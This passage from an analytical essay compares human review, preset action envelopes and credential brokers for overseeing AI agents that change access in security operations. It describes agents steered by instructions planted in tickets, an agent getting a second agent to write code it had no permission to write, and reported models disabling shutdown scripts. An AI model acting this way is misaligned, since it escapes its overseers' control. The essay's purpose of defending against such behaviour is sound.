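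These rules would make a reviewer's job easier, but none of them requires a reviewer for each action. An agent authorised to grant roles on its own could follow them all and still grant every role without review. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that Microsoft has not yet trained models on the code and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even then, training could not guarantee obedience, just as an instruction in a prompt cannot.

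Nadella's essay of 10 October 2026 treats AI models as "insider risks" without assuming that they are malicious. Financial Express' *'Insider risks'* quotes him as saying that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. Companies already manage this risk with trusted employees by separating duties and keeping records that the employees cannot edit. NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) lists the corresponding principles for models: a model should not be able to grant itself permissions, and a separate model or independent mechanism should help verify any high-impact action.

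But Nadella also wrote that companies cannot treat AI systems as black boxes and "simply accept or reject" what they recommend. He wants systems whose behaviour companies can observe, test and contain. This is a criticism of relying on review alone. A broker would meet his demand to separate intelligence from authority at least as well as a human approver would.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

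Article 14, the European Union's main rule on human oversight of AI, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar means. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The article does not require a person to approve each action. Its strictest provision requires two people to confirm a result and applies to remote biometric identification.

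Article 14 of the EU AI Act probably doesn't cover most agents that change access. It applies only to high-risk systems, which are mainly either safety components of regulated products or systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Managing a company's login rules is not on the list. The list does include safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but the Act's recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. An agent could still be covered if it also has a listed use, such as evaluating employees' behaviour at work for their managers.

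The Act originally applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to 2 December 2027. A company that has a person review its agent's changes will usually do so for its own reasons.

### Approving without reading

The main objection to reviewing every change is that people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Similarly, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts about drug prescriptions.

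These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and a reviewer approves 930. The 70 rejections may include all 10 harmful requests or none, so the 93% approval rate doesn't show whether the review is effective. Doctors, too, often have good reasons to override alerts, since many concern risks they already know about. The relevant measure is the share of harmful requests that reviewers reject, which companies rarely track.

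Experiments on visual search come closer to measuring that share. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures resembling airport X-rays. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. If access reviewers behave the same way, they will become less careful as the agent improves, because bad requests will be rarer.

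If a reviewer missed 7% of harmful requests when 500 in 1,000 were harmful, and 30% when only 10 were, a better agent would still reduce the number of wrong approvals, from 35 to 3. But the reviewer would be a much weaker safeguard than a test with many obvious errors suggests. An attacker could slip one bad request into a long run of good ones, when the reviewer would be most likely to miss it.

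The way a system asks for approval also matters. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that people clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty website certificates but only 33% of Firefox's. The two browsers had different users, so design may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always click "yes".

Reviewers also have limited time. A company that makes 400 access changes a day and spends three minutes reviewing each one needs 20 hours of review daily, so a single reviewer would have to skim.

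### Asking a second model

Human reviewers can lose attention after hundreds of requests, so a natural response is to have another AI model review them instead. The agencies recommend a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before execution, and Nadella's principle of model diversity is similar.

Anthropic built a reviewing model to replace many of its permission prompts. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to approve. In Anthropic's tests on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the reviewer missed 17%. A tired person may well miss more, but most companies would not accept that rate for changes to administrator rights.

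A model that changes access needs to recognize when the same action is permitted and when it is forbidden. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) built the AuthorizationPairs benchmark to test whether models can do this.

The benchmark has 50 written scenarios in areas such as payments, clinical records and software operations. Each scenario fixes every detail of one operation, such as the amount and the recipient, and presents it with four sets of evidence. Two sets make the operation lawful and two make it forbidden. A refund, for example, is lawful while an employee's delegated authority is active and forbidden after that authority is withdrawn. A reviewer that rejects every refund because refunds are risky will get half the cases wrong, as will one that approves everything.

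Three people with security experience labelled all 200 cases independently and agreed on 186. They then discussed the other 14 and overturned the initial majority in three of them. So even attentive experts who have the whole file sometimes interpret the same permission differently.

Jing and colleagues tested eight configurations, each a model with its instructions, on 40 of the scenarios, which gave 80 lawful and 80 forbidden requests. An enforcement point carried out an operation only if the reviewer clearly allowed it, so an answer the software could not interpret blocked the request.

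| Configuration | Forbidden requests carried out (of 80) | Lawful requests blocked (of 80) | Unusable answers (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| NeMo Guardrails self-check | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 34 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 4 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 0 | 0 |

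The two Qwen3.5 models are general-purpose, and NeMo's self-check runs on the smaller one. The others are specialised safety models. Qwen3Guard looks for harmful content and cannot accept a company's own policy, so Jing and colleagues included it as a control. It let through 72 of the 80 forbidden requests, because a transfer without permission contains no harmful words. An ordinary content filter in front of an agent that can change access therefore gives a company hardly any protection against unauthorised changes.

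Two perfect scores show that fairly small models can do the task when given the full policy and all the evidence. They also mean that this part of the benchmark cannot distinguish the best reviewers from one another.

### Blocked requests that nobody judged

In a further experiment, Jing and colleagues changed only how they asked for the decision. They asked for a single verdict in *direct review*, and in *structured review* they also asked for the policy's requirements, the findings and the supporting evidence, which an auditor would want. With Qwen3.5-9B, structured review let through no forbidden requests. But 125 of its 160 answers were unusable, mostly because of formatting errors, and it completed only 10 of the 80 lawful requests. It correctly denied 22 of the 80 forbidden requests, and the other 58 failed because the software could not read the answer.

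This reviewer had a perfect record if we count only blocked attacks, but staff at a company would soon switch it off or give the agent broader permissions to get around it.

Forcing the model's output into a fixed format made every answer usable, and the number of completed lawful requests rose from 10 to 71, compared with 60 under direct review. But the repaired reviewer rejected two lawful requests that direct review had accepted, including a $75 refund by an employee authorized for up to $100. Because the total improved despite these two rejections, Jing and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed list of lawful requests that every new version of a reviewer must still approve.

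The same reviewer can also give different answers from one run to the next. In three runs of direct review with some randomness in the model's output, Qwen3.5-9B approved 3, 0 and 14 of the same 80 forbidden requests. A company that tested it only once and got the result of 0 would have concluded that it made no wrong approvals.

### When another reviewer makes things worse

The second part of AuthorizationPairs uses 1,594 requests from public examples for two policy engines, OpenFGA and Cedar, whose decisions serve as the correct answers. Three models reviewed the 1,215 test requests, of which the engines permitted 767 and forbade 448. Jing and colleagues then combined the models' verdicts so that a request passed only if all three models allowed it.

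| Reviewers | Wrong approvals (of 448) | Lawful requests approved (of 767) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard | 0 | 586 |
| All three | 0 | 502 |

Adding the larger Qwen model to the smaller one removed 260 wrong approvals but only 8 lawful ones. Adding Safeguard to the larger Qwen model removed its only wrong approval but vetoed 171 lawful requests. Safeguard scored perfectly on the written scenarios, so its good result on one kind of policy did not carry over to another.

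A company could send rejected requests to a person instead of blocking them. Suppose it receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them forbidden, and the models make errors at the same rates as in the test. With the larger Qwen model alone, the person would receive about 230 requests, nearly half of them forbidden. Adding Safeguard would raise the total to about 2,440, with only 4% forbidden. Safeguard would recreate the conditions in which people stop paying attention, to prevent an error that the Qwen model made once in 448 attempts.

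This arrangement also departs from part of the original view, since no person sees the requests the models approve. The results support the arrangement only for single decisions with complete evidence. AuthorizationPairs does not cover tasks with many steps, and Jing and colleagues did not test an agent that tries to mislead its reviewer.

### What a reviewer needs to see

Qwen3.5-27B's one wrong approval let Bob view a folder because he owned a document inside it, although owning the document gave him no rights over the folder. Safeguard wrongly refused to let Diana view an expense claim she had submitted, because it did not apply the rules that made submitters editors and editors viewers. Both mistakes concern effective permission, which a policy engine can calculate exactly. It makes little sense to have a person or a language model work it out from raw rules when software can display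 the answer.

A typical approval screen for the contractor's Helpdesk membership might show his name, the group and the agent's statement that he needs access for onboarding. A useful one would also show that the membership opens a path to the payroll file. The reviewer needs to know who made the request and what that person is allowed to ask for, since the agent may be a confused deputy, using its own privileges for someone who lacks them. These facts should come directly from the directory and the policy engine, because a manipulated agent could supply false ones to get its request approved.

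The reviewer adds information the software lacks, such as whether a contractor is still on the project or whether payroll runs tonight. Knowing how long the access will last and how to undo it helps the reviewer decide. The approval has to apply to the exact change the system then makes.

Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, built a laboratory system along these lines for responding to attacks on school and university networks. Fixed rules determine how serious an alert is and which response applies. A language model explains the situation to an administrator but cannot change either decision or access the firewall. If the administrator approves, the system checks again, immediately before blocking an address, that the address is not on a protected list. It records the approval separately from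 the result, because a firewall can fail to carry out an approved change.

A company can check whether its reviewers are reading requests by occasionally inserting a harmful one that the system will not carry out even if they approve it. Airports test their security staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. Inserting these requests measures the share of harmful requests that reviewers catch, and it means reviewers see harmful requests more often.

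Good review is still slow, and the delay sometimes causes harm. Huynh and colleagues require an administrator's approval for medium-risk alerts. For high-risk alerts, they let the system block the attacker first, if policy permits, and have the language model prepare its analysis afterwards.

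## The case for acting alone within limits fixed in advance

Supporters of the second view still want people to decide what an agent may do, but in advance, because an attacker can use every minute an approver takes. People authorise an *action envelope*, and the agent then acts within it without asking.

Deciding in advance can also lead to better decisions. An analyst woken at 3 a.m. has a few minutes and one screen, while someone writing an envelope ahead of time can ask the payroll team when its server must stay up, try the action on a spare machine and have a colleague look for mistakes. It saves time as well. Suppose the company with 400 access changes a day, instead of spending 20 hours every day reviewing them, spends 20 hours once to write 20 envelope entries that cover 350 of those changes. Its reviewers then have 50 left to read each day, which takes two and a half hours.

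The drawback is that a badly written entry lets through every change it covers until somebody corrects it, whereas a reviewer's wrong approval lets through one bad change.

### What the speed figures measure

The best-known number in the argument about speed, 22 seconds, comes from the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers incidents that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, investigated in 2025. ISACA (2026), an association of IT auditors and security managers, describes the 22 seconds as the entire time from an attacker's entry to the end of the attack, too short for a human analyst to respond.

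Mandiant measured the median time between one criminal group first gaining access to a network and handing access to a second group. Some groups specialise in breaking in, for example through fake browser updates, and leave the ransomware to others. In 2022 the median was more than eight hours. Now the first group often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection, so the hand-off is almost immediate.

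The figure therefore doesn't show how soon attackers do damage. Mandiant writes that the second group can use its foothold "on their own timeline". Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that hand-offs occurred in 9% of the year's investigations. In one case, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity. An analyst on duty could have approved isolating the machine in that time. An approval process also makes no difference until somebody detects the intrusion, which often takes much longer. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days.

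A more useful measure is *breakout time*, the period between an attacker's first access and the move to another system. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal attacks in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. ReliaQuest, another security company, found an average of 34 minutes and a minimum of four, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026). An analyst who approved a block five minutes after the break-in would have acted before the average attacker reached another system, but too late to stop the fastest.

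Approval is harder still when the attacker keeps adapting. *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026), a Russian round-up of attack figures, describes an attack on medical organisations in Argentina in which an AI agent changed tactics 29 seconds after a defence blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later it had obtained five credential hashes (scrambled passwords that attackers can try to crack) from a server that manages network logins. Defenders who approve each countermeasure separately might need a new approval every half-minute.

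But approval is rarely the only delay. The same round-up covers an attack by AI agents on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure in September 2026. The institute's team took 19 minutes to detect the intrusion, 19 hours to prepare a first response and another nine hours to contain the attack.

Vendors' comparisons tend to obscure this. ReliaQuest claims that containment takes an average of four minutes with agents and 16 hours by hand. According to Help Net Security's *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks* (2026), Blackpoint Cyber sells an agent that, when its confidence is high, contains compromised Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts by itself in under two minutes on average. The fairer comparison is between an agent that acts alone and one that prepares the response for a person to approve. In *SENTINEL-RL*, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild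 (2026) measured a median of 6.3 seconds from the first warning to a recommendation on the analyst's screen. If the analyst then takes two minutes to approve it, the response still comes well before the average breakout. Acting alone matters most against the fastest attacks and when no analyst is watching.

### Writing an entry

An envelope consists of entries, each authorising one kind of action. An invented company might write this one for isolating staff laptops.

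| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assets | The 600 laptops in the "Standard staff" group, except those of IT administrators and payroll staff |
| Action | Block all network traffic to and from one laptop, except its connection to the monitoring server |
| Maximum duration | Eight hours, unless the on-call analyst ends the block sooner or extends it |
| Approval | None for the first five laptops in an hour; the on-call analyst approves any more. The head of security operations authorised this entry and must renew it every three months |
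| Rollback | Remove the blocking rule that the agent added, and no other rule, then confirm that the laptop can connect. Staff rehearse this monthly |
| Log | The alert, the laptop, the exact rule, the start and end times, and confirmation that the block worked, stored where the agent cannot edit them |

The hourly limit is there because individually permitted actions add up. Without it, a faulty detector could lead the agent to isolate all 600 laptops without ever violating the entry.

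By contrast, an entry such as "block suspicious traffic" specifies no machines or end time and gives staff nothing definite to undo. Software can check whether a laptop belongs to a group, but it cannot check whether traffic is suspicious without relying on somebody's judgement. If that judgement is the agent's, the agent sets the limits of its own authority. An attacker could also send odd-looking traffic from the payroll server to get the agent to cut the server off.

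*AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) gives its agent a fixed list of actions, such as revoking a session, restricting privileges or only monitoring. The agent first does a dry run, recording what it would do without doing it, and sends high-impact plans to an analyst. Naming the actions helps, but "restrict privileges" still doesn't specify whose privileges, which ones or for how long.

Entries should also not depend on what today's model can do. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, describes an agent that helped Anthropic's staff during incidents and could read logs, post in Slack and draft documents. In November 2025 Anthropic gave it a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, with no human yet present, the agent found the cause and asked a second agent over Slack to write a fix. The safeguards held because a person reviewed the fix before it went live, but the first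 agent had no permission to write code itself. An envelope therefore has to cover what an agent can get other agents to do. Clinton recommends removing forbidden actions from an agent's tools entirely.

### Operating limits from self-driving cars

Regulators of self-driving cars use the term *operational design domain* for the conditions in which a car may drive itself, for example on motorways in dry weather. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts the idea to agents that respond to cyberattacks. It sets limits on the assets, time windows, data sensitivity and responses for which an agent may act alone.

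ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

The right-hand side contains every combination of the four, and the envelope is a chosen subset of those combinations. A separate list for each of the four would allow too much. If a company wants its agent to isolate laptops and slow down traffic to the payroll server, a list of assets (laptops, payroll server) and a list of responses (isolate, slow down) would also let the agent isolate the payroll server.

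| Dimension | Allowed in Kang and colleagues' example | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Computers outside production, test identities | Production roles, customer-facing services |
| Time | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, deployments, change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow down, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the whole organisation, change policies across several organisations |

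Strong evidence can temporarily widen the limits on what an agent may do alone. For example, a severe ransomware warning, combined with a recent check that the systems involved are trustworthy, might let the agent isolate a production server. This is sensible, but it gives an attacker a reason to forge the warning.

The framework has four *control states*. In s0 the agent proposes and a person decides. In s1 it acts alone but must be able to undo the action within a set time. In s2 it takes high-impact actions that somebody has authorised beforehand, and a person reviews them afterwards. In s3 it stops, and its authority shrinks to a minimum. The first three states correspond to tiers of obligation. Tier 1 requires only ordinary AI governance, Tier 2 adds tested rollback and a way to override the agent, and Tier 3 adds independent validation and financial responsibility. Tier 3 actions that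 affect identities or customer-facing systems also need approval from two people, so at this level the framework comes close to the first view.

Kang and colleagues also treat human oversight as measurable, using P_int, the probability that a qualified person can override the agent within a set time. A company can estimate P_int from drills and response logs, but many would struggle to do so. In an ISACA poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident.

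After an incident, a score L indicates how much accountability falls on the company that deployed the agent:

L = α · [action outside the envelope] + β · (1 − P_int) + γ · [due-care conditions broken]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, and the weights α, β and γ are a policy choice. The due-care conditions include secure logs, independent testing and rehearsed overrides. L does not set damages. Investigators also examine other parties' records, because a vendor may be responsible for an unsafe update, or a cloud provider for logs that never arrived.

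### A migration mistaken for ransomware

In one of Kang and colleagues' scenarios, a Tier 2 agent sees a program renaming large numbers of files on a critical application server. Ransomware often does this, but here the renaming is part of a bulk migration that the company has approved. The agent isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes the application's service account, and a customer-facing service stops working.

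The logs are complete, a person could have intervened in time, and the rollback works. The envelope was at fault because nobody had entered the migration window. With invented weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a P_int of 0.9, L is 0.5 + 0.03 + 0 = 0.53, almost all from the first term. The company bears most of the responsibility, though the supplier should have tested how the agent handles changing data.

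Kang and colleagues would have the agent recommend actions rather than take them whenever information about planned changes is missing. They would also require two independent signs of ransomware before containment, and would suspend the agent's Tier 2 authority if false alarms recur on the same kind of critical system.

The first remedy works only if somebody keeps the change calendar up to date, and it gives attackers a reason to strike during migrations. The second remedy depends on choosing the signs well. A migration can cause both mass renaming and heavy disk activity, so one of the signs should be something a migration would not produce, such as a ransom note.

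The agent in the scenario also should never have had the power under Tier 2 to freeze a service account on a critical system. Kang and colleagues use that action as their own example of a high-impact action, which belongs in Tier 3. A company can avoid this mistake by assigning tiers to combinations of action and asset instead of to agents.

### Two hours in a cyber range

Kang and colleagues worked through their scenarios on paper. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a *cyber range*, a network of virtual machines for practising attack and defence. Theirs had 37 machines, including a payroll server. An automated attack tool had two hours to break into them while simulated employees exchanged emails and opened files.

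The defending agent checked for new alerts every 30 seconds. It could power off a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network, but could not reverse either action. Nyberg and colleagues deducted points for harm caused by the attacker or by the agent's own actions. For the payroll server, they deducted 7 points at each step if the attacker controlled it, 5 if the agent had powered it off and 2.5 if the agent had blocked its traffic.

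They ran 134 episodes with four kinds of defender. One did nothing, one acted on every alert it could, and two had learned by trial and error in a simulator, one of them with false and missing alerts added to its training. Five people experienced in reading logs also tried the task. The table gives average costs with simulated employees at work. The focused attacker took the fastest route to the payroll server, and the exploring attacker chose targets more randomly.

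| Defender | Focused: intrusion | Focused: lost service | Focused: total | Exploring: intrusion | Exploring: lost service | Exploring: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Acted on every alert | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Learned | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| Learned with noisy alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
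| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

All three active agents reduced the damage from intrusion, but against the focused attacker each did more harm than it prevented. The best of them prevented 1,228 points of intrusion damage but caused 4,157 points of lost service. Against the exploring attacker, the same agent prevented more harm than it caused, while the other two were still worse than having no agent. People did far better overall because they recognised false alarms, many of which came from employees' ordinary work.

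This counts against agents that act on raw alerts, but it is a weak test of the speed argument. The attack needed about two hours to reach its goal, and the five volunteers had nothing else to do. The agents also had no real limits set in advance. Wrongly blocking the payroll server for the full two hours would lose 600 points, and a 30-minute limit on blocks would reduce that loss to 150.

Some of the mishaps show why an entry needs so much detail. An early version of the blocking command also cut off the machine's alerts, so the agent could no longer see what happened on it. Some commands never ran because a queue was full, but the agent recorded them as having run. Nyberg and colleagues had to drop a command for removing user accounts because the attacker usually took over the root account, and removing that account broke the machine.

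Milder actions may give better results. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a simulation of 1,000 attacks on a factory defended by an agent. The agent could demand stronger authentication, record sessions or set up decoys, but it could not block critical traffic without approval. Attackers reached the factory's physical process in 3.3% of cases, compared with 24.7% under fixed controls and 7.1% under simple threshold rules. Real attackers may behave differently from the simulated ones.

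### What can be undone

Most preset limits let agents take reversible actions alone, but researchers disagree about which actions are reversible. Kang and colleagues let an agent isolate a single machine. Vallabhaneni and colleagues let theirs quarantine a mailbox but classify disconnecting a machine as irreversible and require approval. It makes more sense to judge reversibility by whether the company can undo the consequences than by whether it can undo the setting. By that standard, isolating a spare laptop is reversible, but isolating the payroll server on payday is not, because reconnecting it, which takes seconds, would not fix the consequences of a missed payroll run.

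Granting a privilege can be much harder to undo. Suppose an analyst removes the contractor from the Helpdesk group an hour after the agent added him. The rollback deletes *member* from P[contractor, Helpdesk], which exactly reverses the agent's change. But during that hour, the contractor added himself to Database Admins. P[contractor, Database Admins] still contains *member*, so he can still open the payroll file. Even if the analyst finds and removes that entry too, the contractor may already have copied the file.

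Switching off a control has similar effects. A rollback script restores the setting but does not undo what happened while the control was off. If an agent disables the audit log for ten minutes, switching it back on does not recover the missing records. If the agent disables endpoint protection, an intruder can install a program that remains after the protection is restored.

In Harrison and colleagues' access matrix model, commands test only whether certain rights are present, never whether they are absent. Deleting a right therefore cannot make a previously refused command succeed. In this model, a mistaken removal can interrupt somebody's work but, unlike a mistaken grant, cannot give anyone new access to the payroll file.

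In real systems, removing someone from a group can also weaken security. If a company requires a second factor from members of a certain group, removing an employee from that group makes it easier to log in as her. A company therefore has to classify a change by its effect on what people can do, rather than by the command's name.

### Different envelopes for tightening and loosening

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five criteria for how much autonomy an agent should have over an action: the action's consequences, reversibility, urgency, ease of verification and exposure to attackers. Temporarily isolating a laptop is a good candidate for autonomy on most of these criteria, while granting administrator rights is a poor one on nearly all of them and is rarely urgent. The need for speed is therefore a much stronger argument for letting agents tighten access on their own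 than for letting them loosen it.

Within limits fixed in advance, an agent could still usefully loosen controls on its own for routine work. For example, it might activate a role for two hours for an engineer whom an administrator has already made eligible. The limits should exclude roles that let the holder grant access to others, because those grants could outlast the two hours. They should also bar the agent from switching off audit logs and endpoint protection. If broken protection software is stopping a critical service, the agent can prepare the command and page someone to decide whether to run it.

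Letting a restriction expire loosens security. When the block on a laptop expires, the laptop reconnects, even if the intruder's program is still running. An eight-hour limit is reasonable for a laptop, because an employee who cannot work will soon call the service desk. The limit for the payroll server has to be much shorter, and the agent should alert an analyst as soon as the block starts.

Tightening controls can also cause widespread harm. In another of Kang and colleagues' scenarios, a server's clock drifts after maintenance, so employees' one-time login codes, which depend on the time, stop working. An agent mistakes the failed logins for an attack and revokes credentials across the whole company. Kang and colleagues would bar the agent from revoking credentials on that scale, require two people to approve such an action, and have the agent slow down login attempts instead. An attacker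 could cause the same lockout on purpose by entering wrong codes for many accounts. The envelope should therefore exempt the emergency accounts that staff would need to restore access, and software outside the agent should enforce the exemption.

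## The case for a separate service that holds the authority

An envelope does not by itself prevent an agent from exceeding it. If an agent meant to isolate only staff laptops uses an account that can also isolate the payroll server, the limit works only as long as the agent follows it. Supporters of the third view would let the agent read, plan and request changes, but give it no credential that can change anything. A separate service, the broker, would make each permitted change.

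The main advantage of a separate service is that the company no longer has to know what the agent intends. Whether the agent was tricked by text planted in a ticket, misunderstood Maria, or is pursuing a goal of its own, it can only submit a request. Safeguards inside the agent's own software don't offer this protection. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, point out that an agent able to run Python code in its own process can replace the library that is supposed to check it. They cite experiments by Palisade Research in which AI models rewrote or disabled a shutdown script, in some trials despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.

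### From proposal to signed record

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a detailed design for a broker and a prototype built for Amazon's cloud (AWS) and Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines. A change goes through seven steps.

1. **Proposal.** The agent writes a *contract* that names the operation, the target, the exact parameters and any limits.
2. **Admission.** A separate admission service checks the contract against company policy, using fixed rules or a panel of validators.
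3. **Certificate.** If the contract passes, the admission service signs a certificate. It contains the contract, the state of the target at that moment, a validity window, the policy version, a single-use number and the current *revocation epoch*. The epoch is a company-wide counter, and raising it cancels every outstanding certificate at once.
4. **Verification.** The broker runs eight checks, all of which must pass.
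5. **Scoped identity.** The broker reserves the single-use number and obtains a temporary credential for this operation on this target. It lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes and 15 minutes on AWS, the shortest period AWS allows.
6. **Effect.** The broker makes the change.
7. **Record.** The broker signs a record of the result. If a check failed, it signs a record of the refusal and the reason instead.

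The certificate requirement can be enforced only if AWS or Kubernetes rejects changes from everyone except the broker and the temporary identities it creates. Otherwise, an agent with an old administrator key could skip all seven steps.

The other two views fit into the admission step, where a person could approve each contract or the entries of an envelope could serve as the policy. A broker therefore determines who can make a change, but not who should decide on it.

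### Opening a port for one hour

He and Yu give the example of an agent that opens a firewall port for a new service. Suppose a finance team needs its reporting server to read from the payroll server, which is on a separate network segment, between 2 and 3 p.m. The agent proposes opening port 443 on the payroll segment to the reporting server's address. At 1:58 the admission service issues a certificate valid until 2:05, and at 2:00 the request reaches the broker.

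| Check | Question for this request | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Did the admission service sign this certificate, and is it unaltered? | Refuse |
| Match | Are the operation, firewall group, port and address the ones in the contract? | Refuse |
| Time | Is the certificate still valid? | Refuse |
| Policy version | Is the policy the same as at admission? | Refuse, or send back for admission |
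| Revocation | Is the epoch the same as at admission? | Refuse, also when the broker cannot read the counter |
| Drift | Is the payroll segment still as it was at 1:58, within a set tolerance? | Refuse, or send back for admission |
| Replay | Is this the first use of the single-use number? | Refuse |
| Enforceability | Can AWS or the broker enforce every limit in the contract? | Refuse |

If all eight pass, the broker obtains a credential that can only add inbound rules to the payroll segment's firewall group. AWS may be unable to restrict that credential to a single port, so the request goes through the broker's proxy, which compares the port and address with the contract before forwarding it.

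If the broker crashes midway, it treats the certificate as used unless it can confirm that AWS never made the change. The agent then has to apply for a new one.

The one-hour limit is harder to enforce. The validity window limits when the broker may open the port, and the credential expires by itself, but the firewall rule has no end time. The port stays open until somebody closes it, and that change needs another certificate. The broker's safeguards can block that change. If security staff raise the epoch at 2:30 because of an intrusion, they also cancel any certificate already issued for closing the port at 3:00. If the revocation service is down at 3:00, the broker fails closed and the port stays open. A sensible addition would be a timer inside the broker that can remove only rules the broker has added and that works even when the revocation service is down.

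### Tests on live cloud services

He and Yu tested the broker with 1,000 cases of each of nine faults, such as altered requests, reused certificates and an unreachable revocation service. The broker refused them all, but when the revocation service was unreachable, it did so only after its stored copy of the epoch had expired, which took five seconds. Since the broker has a check for each of these faults, the result mainly confirms that the code follows the design. It is weaker evidence about attacks the designers did not think of.

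The speed results are more informative. The broker added a median of 28 milliseconds to a change on Kubernetes and 137 on AWS, although the paper's conclusion gives 195. Nearly two-thirds of the AWS delay came from looking up the current state of the firewall. Even the fastest breakout that CrowdStrike recorded took 27 seconds, which leaves ample time for either delay. But the measurements exclude the time taken to admit the contract, so a broker is this fast only if software admits it. If a person has to approve it, the wait is as long as under the first view.

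### Where other designs put the boundary

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) places the boundary between the agent's reasoning and its tools. The system translates each request into a standard form, so that "Deploy the payments service to production" and two differently worded tool calls become the same action with one digital fingerprint. A policy check then permits the action, denies it or defers it to a person. The program that carries out actions accepts only a signed approval tied to that fingerprint.

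Faramesh blocks unauthorized actions at the tool, while He and Yu's design blocks them at the cloud platform. If the agent finds an old administrator key in a configuration file, AWS itself rejects the key in a correctly configured version of He and Yu's design. In Faramesh, the tool would reject a call without an approval, but the key might still work if the agent contacts AWS directly.

Fatmi tested the design on a single computer. None of 10,000 direct calls to the tool got through without an approval, nor did any of 10,000 calls made through a different software library. But Fatmi also reports "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, defined as one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid approval. Taken literally, this means that seven in 10,000 attempts executed without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test injected, which leaves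 it unclear whether those actions ran.

*The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published by the network company Cloudflare, enforces access at two points, the network and the *harness*, which is the software that passes on the model's tool calls. Each task has a ceiling, set by the overlap between an approved template, the authority of the person who started the task and the data owner's rules. A task that Maria starts therefore cannot exceed her own permissions, which removes the service desk agent's usual way of becoming a confused deputy.

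During a task, the agent can lose permissions but never gain them. Silverlock's hypothetical example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night. At the start, it is also allowed to open support cases with the processor. When the report arrives, the harness closes the routes to the processor and its support desk before showing the report to the model. One ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do this, but the harness blocks it, and the network would block a direct connection. He and Yu's broker compares each request with that request's own certificate, so it would need another rule to account for what the agent had already read.

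OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends using several layers of control and placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For instance, a payment system should enforce its own payment limits, and a code repository should itself block unsafe changes. By the same reasoning, the firewall service should block any request to expose the payroll segment to the internet. A credential broker is one of these layers. OpenAI warns that a broker can stop issuing credentials, but tokens it has already issued keep working until they expire or someone revokes them.

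For access changes, He and Yu's placement is probably the hardest to bypass, because the system that holds the permissions also rejects changes made by any other route. The additional layers are still useful when the broker approves something it shouldn't.

### Permissions computed for each task

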